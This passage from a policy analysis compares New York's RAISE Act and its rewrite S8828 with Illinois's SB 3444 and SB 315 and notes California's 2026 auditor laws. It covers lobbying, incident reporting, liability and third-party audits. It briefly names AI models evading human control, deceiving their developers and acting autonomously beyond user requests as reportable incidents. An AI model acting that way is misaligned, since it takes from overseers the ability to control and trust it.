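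The American Innovators Network also advertised to voters. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the network had spent almost $60,000 since late June on Google ads against the bill, which were shown more than six million times. Between June and early August, it spent another $57,000 to $70,000 on Facebook ads about the RAISE Act and other bills. Some of the Facebook ads offered readers a form letter to send to the governor's office. The network's webpage, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, asked readers to tell Hochul to veto the bill and collected phone numbers for recurring text messages. The San Francisco Public Press places more than $100,000 of this advertising in the weeks before Hochul's December deadline, but Transformer's figures show that much of it ran during the summer.

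Some of the advertising was misleading. American Innovators Network's *Stop the RAISE Act* warned that early-stage startups "could be forced to shut down". The June text applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, which few early-stage startups have done. The network could more plausibly have argued that the law would hurt startups indirectly if large developers responded by withholding models that startups build on.

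Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations. He joked that the advertisements and text messages claimed the act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". A super PAC was also attacking Bores, who was running for Congress.

Supporters of the bill also put pressure on Hochul. On 12 December, New York parents asked her to sign it as passed, in a letter posted by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group. Some of them had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media. The group's press release quotes *The Verge*'s count of more than 150 signatories. The bill would have done little about the harms those families had suffered, since it dealt with disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. On the forum LessWrong, a post titled *Consider calling the NY governor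 about the RAISE Act* asked New Yorkers to oppose any amendment that would bring the bill down to "parity with SB 53".

Supporters and opponents of the bill both raised money for the governor, who was seeking re-election in 2026. In October, Bores co-hosted a Manhattan event for AI experts and engineers that raised nearly $250,000 for her campaign. The governor also raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backed the super PAC, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. The San Francisco Public Press reported both fundraisers, citing the *New York Times*. The governor's spokesperson said that donations did not affect her decisions. The fundraisers are weak evidence that they did, because any influence from the supporters' money should have worked against that of the opponents' money.

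### Three texts compared

Hochul's proposal leaked within days. Lapowsky (2025), in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, described it based on two sources who had seen the markup, one of whom described her message as "Take it or leave it". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* confirmed that the markup replaced the original bill with nearly verbatim text from California's SB 53. Hochul had until 20 December to decide, which left the sponsors less than two weeks to negotiate.

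The table's December column relies on these reports and on City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The last column comes from the text of S8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | S8828, enacted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing to train such models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the proposal |
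| Smaller models trained on the output of larger ones | Count as frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Reportable incidents | Critical harm, or any of four kinds of event that show an increased risk of it | California's definition | California's definition |
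| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Court orders | Attorney general may seek them | Not reported | Not mentioned |
| New state office | None | None reported | Office within the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
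| Effective date | 90 days after becoming law | Not reported | 1 January 2027 |

The change of scope matters most for developers that spend far more than they earn. City & State points out that AI companies can raise enormous sums from investors with little or no revenue. A company that spent $300 million on training and earned $50 million a year would have had every duty under the June text. Under S8828, it has only the lighter duties that California also gives developers below the revenue threshold, and the attorney general cannot fine it for neglecting them. The new law also applies these lighter duties to some companies that the June text left out, because it covers developers that pass 10^26 operations cheaply.

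One of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook" by removing the rule on knowledge distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. The sponsors had wanted the rule to cover companies like DeepSeek. But the June text would have covered such a company only if it had also spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. Neither version would have covered a developer that distilled one good model for $6 million and spent little else.

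The ban on unsafe releases received the most attention, but S8828 also dropped two related requirements. The June text required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to write a protocol that would appropriately reduce that risk if they followed it. These duties gave the state a loose standard for judging a company's precautions, whereas S8828 holds a company only to the framework it wrote itself.

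The rewrite also removed court orders, a change that has had less coverage. Under the June text, the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. This was the bill's main way to enforce the law before harm occurred, and Anthropic had objected to a similar power in SB 1047. S8828 provides only for fines, so the attorney general would need to rely on another law to seek such an order.

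S8828 is stricter than the June text in a few respects. It lowers the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, covers disasters in which a model evades human control, and requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also explicitly requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, whereas the June text required it only to "implement" a protocol.

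### A broken filter under each text

The sponsors counted the 72-hour reporting deadline as a victory, and it is much shorter than California's 15 days, but S8828 makes far fewer events reportable than the June text did.

Suppose a developer relies on a filter to stop its model from helping people make biological weapons. The filter fails over a weekend. On Monday, 1 March 2027, staff discover the failure and find that one customer received expert instructions for producing a dangerous virus. Nobody has been hurt, and the customer had signed up under a false name.

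The June text covered a "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and the instructions are good evidence of that risk. The developer would have had to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division by 4 March. The police could then have begun looking for the customer.

Under S8828, the developer has nothing to report because nobody has accessed the model's weights, the model has not deceived its developer, and no harm has occurred. As in California, the 24-hour rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents.

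If the customer releases the virus in June and kills 60 people, the developer must report within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that its model contributed. California would allow 15 days. New York could therefore get the report up to 12 days sooner, but still three months after a warning might have prevented the attack. If the virus kills 20 people, the developer may not have to report at all. The law defines a catastrophic risk by a toll of more than 50, so the developer could argue that none materialized.

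The same problem affects stolen model weights, which the June text covered but S8828 covers only after a death or injury. Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, told the San Francisco Public Press that the senator had written the June provision on theft "because we intended to close a loophole". The newspaper slightly overstates the original duty by calling it unconditional. It applied only if there was evidence that the theft increased the risk of critical harm, though this would rarely be hard to show for a leading model.

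### What the sponsors won back

Bores and Gounardes restored the 72-hour deadline and the rule that a reasonable belief is enough to start it. They also changed the duty to publish a framework. California's law requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" various risks, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. In July 2025 trade associations had asked in writing for California's bill to stop requiring "specific detail" about safety practices, and Wiener removed the requirement in September. The New York sponsors at least partly reversed that change in their own law.

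More detail also makes the law easier to enforce. A company can be caught skipping tests if it has described which ones it runs and when, but it can hardly break a promise only to "consider" outside testing.

The new office may prove more valuable than either change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law "as needed", and that California's agency lacks such broad power. The firm thinks the department could take a leading role, as it has in cybersecurity. The department's office may also consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It might use this power to ask for early reports of thefts or failed safeguards, but a developer could object in court that the legislature had deliberately defined incidents more narrowly.

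Large developers must also register with the office, name their main owners and share the office's running costs. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Neither the June text nor California's law requires registration. If a large developer wants to send its internal risk summaries less often than every three months, the New York office must agree to the schedule.

Gounardes told City & State that the result was "the strongest law in the country". Bores said that they had "moved it beyond SB 53" and shown that a state could require more than California's law did. Both claims were defensible in December 2025, because California had the only comparable law. But the sponsors were comparing the result with SB 53 and Hochul's opening offer, and the negotiation looks much less successful when the result is compared with the bill they had passed.

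In January Gounardes spoke more frankly about what the sponsors had given up, telling the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view". He was happy with the result but not satisfied. The sponsors had little leverage because Hochul could veto the bill, though a veto would also have hurt her politically if the polls were right.

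### The governor's stated reason

In her approval message, Hochul wrote that the June bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That criticism was fair for parts of the bill. It banned releases and imposed fines of up to $30 million based on whether risks were "unreasonable" and safeguards "appropriate", but did not explain either term. Its list of incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", but AI agents that work for hours on a task take many steps that nobody specifically requested. A developer would have had 72 hours to decide whether one of those steps was evidence of a greater risk of disaster.

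Lack of specificity, the reason Hochul gave, explains the loss of the release ban much better than it explains the smaller fines, the new threshold or the later reports. A fine of up to $10 million is as specific as one of up to $1 million. A threshold of $100 million in computing costs takes more work to calculate than one based on revenue, but the June text set out how to do it. Hochul could also have defined the incidents more precisely without delaying reports until someone had died.

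Her description of the changes also overstated how much was new. The message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), refers to "certain clarifications", including requirements to publish frameworks with standardized criteria and to report incidents within 72 hours. The June bill already required developers to publish a protocol and report incidents within 72 hours, though S8828 does add standardized criteria by listing ten topics that every framework must cover. Berman and Oberfield credit Hochul with making clear that a developer may argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, but the June text already allowed this.

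Two opponents, the American Innovators Network and NetChoice, had also called the bill vague. Hochul may have taken the criticism from them, but her own lawyers are equally likely to have noticed the problem, because vagueness is the most common complaint about any bill that relies on words like "reasonable".

### Did the industry write it?

City & State quotes Gounardes as saying that technology companies and investors were "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". The San Francisco Public Press goes further and presents the law as showing that wealthy industries have the power to get the legal language they prefer. Its main evidence is a comparison of the two states' texts, in which the provisions New York took from California match the original by about 95 percent.

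This is strong evidence that the drafters worked from SB 53, and Hochul's critics and the sponsors agree that they did. But the figure measures only the provisions that New York borrowed, so a high percentage is not surprising. It is a poor measure of S8828 as a whole, which also contains the new office, its rulemaking power and the registration duty. The newspaper overlooks those additions when it concludes that the two laws are nearly indistinguishable in their effect.

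The match with SB 53 also doesn't show who first wanted the wording. Safety groups sponsored SB 53, Newsom's academic advisers shaped its disclosure rules, and trade associations obtained some of the late cuts. New York adopted all of these contributions when it copied the law. The incident definition is the clearest example of a late cut, made to meet opposition concerns, that New York adopted, and the newspaper notes that copying it took only 12 lines.

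Lapowsky's reporting suggests that Tech:NYC was not behind Hochul's proposal. Her sources said that the proposal went beyond what Tech:NYC had been asking for, and that the association had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. This part of their account is more believable because they disliked the proposal and had no obvious reason to defend Tech:NYC, though they did have a reason to make Hochul look extreme. Tech:NYC declined to comment, so its requests are known only through people on the other side.

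Even if the sources were right about Tech:NYC, other companies may have asked for more. Axios reported that AI companies and startups had been urging major changes to the bill and suggesting that it mirror SB 53 more closely. Hochul's proposal matched that reported request, but the request was general, and Axios did not name the companies or quote a letter. Many people with no contact with the companies could also have thought of copying a law that another large state's governor had just signed.

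One source who had seen the governor's markup told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." This was a guess, since the source knew what Hochul had proposed but not necessarily why. The super PAC's advertisements against Bores began the same week as the proposal, so her staff could hardly have drafted a full replacement for the bill in response to them. Earlier threats of spending could have influenced her.

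The industry groups' reactions after the signing don't show whether they influenced the rewrite, because they would have preferred the new text to the old one either way. Tech:NYC called alignment with California "a positive step" and thanked Hochul. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network appreciated her amendments but still worried about a patchwork of state laws.

The evidence best supports a narrower account than the newspaper's. Hochul's office chose California's text and insisted on it, as Gounardes confirmed, and at least some companies had suggested using that text. No known letter or draft shows a company proposing a particular clause for New York, so the evidence of company influence is much weaker than the evidence of Anthropic's influence on SB 1047.

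### Whether New York should have matched California

Hochul defended the match as good policy in itself. In a statement quoted in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (Schwartz, 2026), she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government failed to act. Tech:NYC similarly argued that the match gave companies operating across state lines clearer expectations. The argument has some merit, because if two states define a catastrophic risk differently, a developer has to assess its models twice, and the extra work doesn't obviously make anyone safer. Having the same rules in two large states also gave Congress a ready model for a national law at a time when Trump was trying to override state rules.

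Critics replied that a copy of SB 53 would achieve very little. Lapowsky compares the idea with the technology industry's campaign to pass similar privacy laws in many states. Even a weak privacy law gives a state's residents new rights, but SB 53 regulates developers, and a framework that OpenAI publishes for California is also available to New Yorkers. On this view, a copy would mainly have let New York's attorney general fine the same companies for the same failures. One source saw little difference between signing a copy and vetoing the bill.

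A second enforcer is more useful than that argument suggests, because California's attorney general may have other priorities, or a court may block one state's law but not the other's. But the argument is a fair criticism of Hochul's December proposal, and it explains why the sponsors fought for additions that California's law lacked.

Another of Lapowsky's sources objected that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that copying it would turn it into a ceiling. Once two large states have the same text, a third that wants stricter rules has to justify disrupting a common standard. The sponsors' additions weakened that effect, and Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring audits.

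New York also copied California's mistakes, including the rule that a theft of model weights must be reported only after an injury. Gounardes had identified this problem and written his bill to avoid it. Uniformity is a poor reason for that choice, because a New York requirement to report thefts would not have conflicted with California's law. Developers would only have had to send one more report. New York's 72-hour deadline also differs from California's without conflicting with it, and only requires developers to report faster. The argument for matching California is much stronger for definitions and document formats, where differences create duplicate work.

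### Eight days in March

The replacement took longer than the sponsors had planned. The June bill was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives that effective date as 19 March 2026. In January, Richling told the San Francisco Public Press that legislators would not be doing their jobs correctly if they missed that date.

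They missed it. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Assembly passed S8828 on 11 March, the legislature delivered it to Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported the signing the same day, and Davis Wright Tremaine gives the same date. New York therefore formally had a ban on unsafe releases and fines of up to $30 million for eight days, until S8828 replaced the text and postponed the start to January 2027.

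Gounardes soon tried to restore part of what he had lost. On 15 May he introduced New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), which would require the new office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill went to the Senate's technology committee. It would again let the state judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, though it would not bring back the release ban. It also addresses Hochul's complaint about specificity better than the June text did, because the office would have to specify its standards before a company could violate them.

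## Illinois SB 3444 and SB 315: a liability shield and an audit mandate

In 2026, Illinois legislators considered two bills that relied on developers' published safety frameworks. SB 3444 would have protected developers who published one from lawsuits after a disaster. SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor to check whether they follow their frameworks, a duty that legislators in California and New York had cut from their bills in 2025. SB 3444 died without a vote, while SB 315 became law with only five votes against it across both chambers.

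### The liability shield in SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on 4 February. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at the time of release. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

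In an ordinary lawsuit, injured people can often win by showing that a company was careless. SB 3444's shield would have made them prove intent or recklessness, which roughly means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Suppose a developer runs the biological weapons test promised in its protocol, carelessly misreads the result and releases the model, and someone uses it to make a virus that kills 150 people. The victims' families would probably have recovered nothing from the developer under SB 3444. The shield would have protected developers only in the worst disasters, so if the virus had killed 60 people, the families could have sued for negligence as usual.

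The conditions for immunity were easy to meet. A protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of seven topics, with proprietary information removed, and the bill set no minimum standard for the safeguards. Read literally, the bill required a developer to follow its protocol only until release, so a company could have promised to monitor for misuse and stopped once the model was out. A developer that foresaw no material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated could skip both documents. The bill also treated compliance with another state's similar law as compliance with its own, so large developers might have gained immunity in Illinois for publishing what California already required them to publish.

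Another clause treated a developer with a similar protocol as compliant if the developer agreed to be bound by the European Union's code of practice or signed a testing agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had suggested the same two alternatives to Newsom in August 2025. The pairing is distinctive enough that the drafters probably knew of OpenAI's proposal, but other companies had made similar commitments and could have suggested the pairing too.

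OpenAI's public position is less clear. Tolomia (2026) relays a *WIRED* report that the company backed SB 3444. Fortune (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who supported the bill's approach because it reduced "the risk of serious harm" while still letting people use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified in April about the value of matching laws across states, but SB 315 did not yet deal with AI at that time. OpenAI later said it had not supported the liability shield.

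SB 3444's transparency rules were hard to separate from its liability shield, even for a company that liked only the rules. The bill did not require any developer to publish a protocol, and it set no penalty for not publishing one. Developers had to publish only if they wanted the shield, so without the shield the bill would have done almost nothing.

Anthropic and the Secure AI Project opposed SB 3444. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that a company with a weak protocol should share liability for a catastrophe. SB 3444 would have removed that deterrent by protecting a developer with a weak protocol as much as one with a strong protocol. Gabriel Weil, a Touro University law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Fortune that the approach was "pretty indefensible", objecting that developers would get nearly total protection in exchange for very little. The bill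 contained no demanding safety duties, which could have made the shield a reasonable trade.

According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate reset the bill's deadline four times and sent it back on 22 May to Assignments, the committee that decides where bills go. The record lists no vote. The Senate was probably clearing out bills that had missed the deadline, whatever their content, since an earlier safety bill with the same title as SB 315 went back to Assignments on the same day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). The move therefore may not mean that senators had chosen audits over immunity, even though they had passed SB 315 the day before.

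### Sixteen days in May

SB 315 began in January 2025 as an unrelated bill. On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced all of its text with AI provisions (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026). She announced the new bill two days later and amended it three more times before the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May. The House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, so outsiders had sixteen days to respond between the first AI text and the last vote.

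The audit clause had been proposed earlier. Another Illinois bill, *SB3261*, which also dealt with chatbots and children, already included third-party audits of large frontier developers. Edly-Allen could have taken the idea from her colleagues, California's July 2025 draft or the safety groups that supported it.

Most of SB 315 closely follows California's law, including its narrow definitions of a critical safety incident and of the employees who get special whistleblower protection. The narrow definition of those employees matters less in Illinois than in California. Illinois's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety in good faith, even if the employer has broken no law. SB 315 adds protection for any employee who reports a violation of the act.

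### Who asked for the May amendments

Shaw Local reports that the amendments followed recommendations and requests from the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (Schweikert, 2026) names the same four parties. Neither article links a particular change to one of them, and neither does any published letter like the one Anthropic sent about SB 1047.

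The table compares the 11 May text of SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026) with the enrolled text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The last column gives any further evidence about who wanted each change.

| Subject | Text of 11 May | Enrolled text | Evidence beyond the joint credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Any third party, following "best practices" | Auditor needs demonstrated competence and access to frontier safety expertise; no financial interest in either direction; pay cannot depend on the result | Strong for Senate Republicans, whose leader raised the problem in committee |
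| What the audit report covers | Detailed assessment of compliance; any noncompliance found; internal controls | Whether the developer "substantially complied"; "material deviations"; internal controls; methods, staff and conflicts of interest | None |
| Sensitive material | Auditor sees unredacted material as necessary | Auditor sees all material reasonably necessary, but developer may require review on its premises and restrict notes and copies | Inference only: developers, including Anthropic, benefit |
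| State's access to the report | Only redactions that federal law requires | Same redactions as in published documents | Inference only: developers benefit |
| Start of audits | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | Inference only: developers, auditors and the agency all gain time |
| Private lawsuits | Only the attorney general may seek penalties | Same, and the act creates no private right to sue | Inference only: developers benefit |
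| Topics in the safety framework | Ten | The same ten | No change to explain |
| Disclosure statements | None | Yearly filing on owners and contacts, with a fee | Inference only: the agency gets information and money |
| Federal alternatives | Can replace incident reporting duties | Can replace the whole act, but only if they require independent audits | None |

A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) made nearly all of these changes on 19 May. The best evidence on whether any single request changed the text concerns the auditor's qualifications. In committee on 13 May, John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, objected that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor. He was right, because the text required auditors to follow best practices but not to have any expertise. Six days later, the amended bill required demonstrated competence and independence.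 Others may have asked for the same change, since safety groups have as much reason as a skeptical senator to want competent auditors.

Illinois probably based the disclosure statements on New York's registration rules, since it adopted the same cost sharing and the same penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file. The emergency management agency had an interest in the money because it must run the new system, but that doesn't show that it proposed the clause. A private company must also list anyone who owns a stake of 5 percent or more, or who owned one in the past five years.

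Shaw Local also reports that the amendments added requirements to the safety framework. The texts before and after the amendments list the same ten topics in the same words, so Shaw Local was probably either referring to the longer list of contents for the audit report or mistaken.

Neither article mentions a change that considerably weakens the audit. The first version would have let the agency and the attorney general read the auditor's report with only the redactions required by federal law. Under the final text, the developer can also remove trade secrets and material it needs to withhold for cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can make the same redactions in the copy it publishes, so the officials who enforce the law may see no more than the public does. The act exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests, so the risk of leaks through such requests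 does not justify withholding this material from officials.

The audit report no longer has to list every failure the auditor finds, only "material deviations", so it can leave out that the company ran a test three days late. But it must now explain the auditor's methods and name the auditor's staff, which helps readers judge whether to trust the report.

The clause on private lawsuits protects developers much less than the shield in SB 3444. It stops people from suing a developer merely for breaking the new act. A separate section, already in the text on 11 May, preserves every right and remedy under existing law. The families of the virus victims could therefore sue for negligence whether 60 or 150 people had died, and could probably cite the company's failure to follow its own framework as evidence.

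Edly-Allen also reversed one change within two days. Under the 19 May amendment, a company would not count as the frontier developer of a version that an unaffiliated person had modified, but the person who modified it might. Trade associations had failed to get a similar limit into California's SB 53. A fourth *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted the Illinois limit on the day of the Senate vote. Neither article explains the deletion.

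The amendments of 19 May also made regulating frontier models an exclusive power of the state, which prevents cities such as Chicago from writing their own rules. Another sentence would have stopped cities from regulating how businesses disclose their use of AI to consumers. It had little to do with catastrophic risk, and a third *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) removed it the next day. The act still contains an apparent drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests but cites Section 30, while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court may have to decide whether the exemption works.

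### The dispute over audits

TechNet still objected on 20 May, after the main amendments, that auditors would make subjective judgments without national standards, certification or clear rules. Under SB 315, auditors mainly check whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency. The act directs them to use "generally accepted auditing standards", which can help them collect evidence and stay independent but don't cover how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

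The auditor will still have to judge what counts as "substantial" compliance, as financial auditors do when they decide whether an error is large enough to matter. The difficulty will depend mainly on the framework. An auditor can easily check a promise to test every model for cyberattack skills before release, but it is nearly impossible to check a promise to take "appropriate" precautions without making the kind of judgment TechNet complained about.

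SB 315 does little to prevent vague promises. It uses California's wording for what a framework must describe, which requires less detail than New York's. It also lacks a rule from California's abandoned audit clause that would have made auditors report any part of a protocol that was too unclear to assess. A company can therefore make its audit easier by promising less. This supports the complaint from Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project that a developer with a poor framework can pass an audit, and suggests that auditors need more detailed frameworks at least as much as they need national standards.

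#### Whether capable auditors exist

Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said that House legal staff and an AI working group of lawmakers had studied whether any companies could do the audits. He told Schweikert that there was "already a developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, along with large international accounting firms. He said this made legislators comfortable keeping the clause.

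His claim is plausible for the audit the act describes. An accounting firm knows how to check whether a company ran a promised test on time, whether the right executive approved a release, and whether staff followed the security rules. It would struggle to judge whether the test could have revealed a dangerous ability. The act lets a firm hire or contract with frontier safety experts to fill that gap, but many of them work for the developers or used to.

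The conflict-of-interest rules may not fully solve this problem. The developer and the auditing firm cannot have a financial interest in each other, but the audit report only has to disclose the conflicts of the individuals who do the work. A former employee of the developer who still owns shares in it could apparently help with the audit if the report disclosed the shares. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The ban on tying payment to the audit's result removes only the most direct financial incentive.

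#### Costs for startups

Jeremy Kudon, the executive director of the American Innovators Network, called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. The argument is weak because only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue need an audit. Even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest of these companies about 1 percent of its annual revenue. The threshold includes affiliates' revenue, so a small developer controlled by a large company would also need an audit, but its parent could pay.

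Kudon told Shaw Local that $500 million would soon be "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. More companies may well cross the threshold, but companies of that size will have lawyers.

He had a better point about the definition of a frontier model, which he worried would cover small companies that adapt open models. The act adds the computing power used for any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so a startup that slightly modifies a very large open model might count as a frontier developer. It would then have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but would not need a framework or an audit. The two sentences that Edly-Allen deleted on 21 May would have addressed this question directly, and the act now leaves it to the courts.

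#### Sensitive material

An auditor who sees a company's security arrangements and unpublished test results might leak them or be hacked. A detailed record of how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous if it got out. The May amendments let developers require auditors to work on site, restrict what auditors write down or copy, and bind them to confidentiality.

These powers are reasonable for the most dangerous material, but the act doesn't limit them to that material. A developer could make an auditor read thousands of routine documents in a locked room without taking notes. The auditor would still have a right to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, and the report must describe the information the auditor reviewed. An auditor who felt obstructed could therefore say so in the report, although the developer would decide what to redact before it was published.

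#### What the audit leaves out

The audit covers compliance with Section 10, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports and false statements, but not with Section 15, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents. An auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework's procedures for identifying incidents, but wouldn't have to check whether it reported them to the state. Oddly, the act sets a stricter audit requirement for a federal substitute, which can replace SB 315 only if it requires audits of incident reporting as well as of risk assessments.

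Supporters nonetheless saw the audit as the bill's main advance. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said that the bill "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". That is a fair comparison with California, which doesn't require an outsider to check a framework. But the public and the state will mostly rely on the auditor's conclusion, since they may not see the evidence behind it.

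Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called SB 315's requirements modest for technology of this scale. He considered the bill a positive development but thought such laws might lock in a low standard instead of leading to stronger ones.

### Why the audit clause survived

The two lopsided votes were on the whole bill, with no separate vote on audits. A legislator who disliked audits could still have voted for the bill to get its transparency rules. The votes show that the audit clause was not objectionable enough to defeat the bill, but they don't show that 162 legislators wanted it.

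As reasons for keeping the audit mandate, Edly-Allen said that audits would ensure compliance, and Didech pointed to the supply of auditors. Schweikert reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout, and both companies testified for it. OpenAI cited the value of a national standard for the most capable models. After the House vote, Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic praised the bill's "enforceable accountability". Illinois legislators could therefore answer TechNet by pointing to the support of two companies that would have to pay for the audits. California's legislators had no such endorsement for an audit clause in 2025, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after the clause was removed.

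These companies' reasons for accepting audits can only be inferred. By May 2026 California already required them to publish frameworks and follow them, so SB 315 mainly added a requirement to pay someone to confirm that they did. Competitors that had been less careful would face the same requirement. OpenAI also wanted a third large state to adopt similar rules, and opposing the bill over one extra clause would have put that at risk. Kudon had the same goal but reached the opposite conclusion, complaining that audits broke the principle of having three states follow one framework.

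The amendments probably helped with Republicans. Curran's complaint led to a quick fix, and party leaders had less reason to fight a bill that included their own requests. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies its sponsorship as "broadly bipartisan". But legislators never voted on the 11 May version, so nobody can tell how many votes the changes gained. The amendments did not win over TechNet, which repeated its objection the day after Edly-Allen filed them.

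The governor's attitude may have mattered as much as the text. Wiener has hinted that audits would have a better chance in California after Newsom leaves office, and Hochul replaced most of New York's bill. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said on the evening of the House vote that he looked forward to signing SB 315. Capitol News Illinois reported that when he signed it, he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar and said many of them were "captive to special interests" that profited from a lack of regulation. Because Pritzker showed no sign of vetoing the bill, the sponsors didn't have to give up the audit clause to save the rest.

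SB 315 was also harder to organize against because it passed both chambers in little more than two weeks, whereas the American Innovators Network had months to advertise against New York's bill while Hochul considered it. Legislators may also have been more worried about AI by 2026. Wisor testified that three leading developers had reported, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could provide meaningful help in building a biological weapon.

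The companies' support and the willing governor are probably the best explanations, because both clearly differed from California's situation in 2025. The evidence for either is circumstantial, and Didech's is still the only explanation from a legislator of why the clause stayed in.

### The 2027 and 2028 dates

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) both report that SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties starting a year later. The enrolled text has no general effective date, but Illinois bills that pass before June normally take effect on the following 1 January, and the House passed SB 315 on 27 May.

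Only two major duties take effect in 2028. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2028, and their annual audits begin on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the disclosure statements and whistleblower rules as starting in 2027. The sections on transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risks set no later date, so those duties should also start in 2027. The framework and the audit are the most demanding parts of the act, which may be why some summaries give the impression that most of it takes effect in 2028.

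In 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarize the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, but Illinois does not require it to have a framework until 2028. In practice, the developer can use the framework it already publishes for California.

Sources also differ slightly on the signing date. Latham & Watkins gives 7 July, while Greenberg Traurig gives 6 July and Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker signed on a Monday, which was 6 July. The difference does not affect anything in the act. Audits start later, and an auditor hired on 1 January 2028 would have no record of compliance with an Illinois framework to examine, so the first informative audit reports will probably not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

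## California in 2026: auditor laws and proposals after the AI agent incidents

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create official lists of AI auditors and rules for their independence. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Illinois, by contrast, requires large developers to hire one but does not certify auditors. Both California bills were introduced in 2025, and SB 813 originally offered developers protection from lawsuits.

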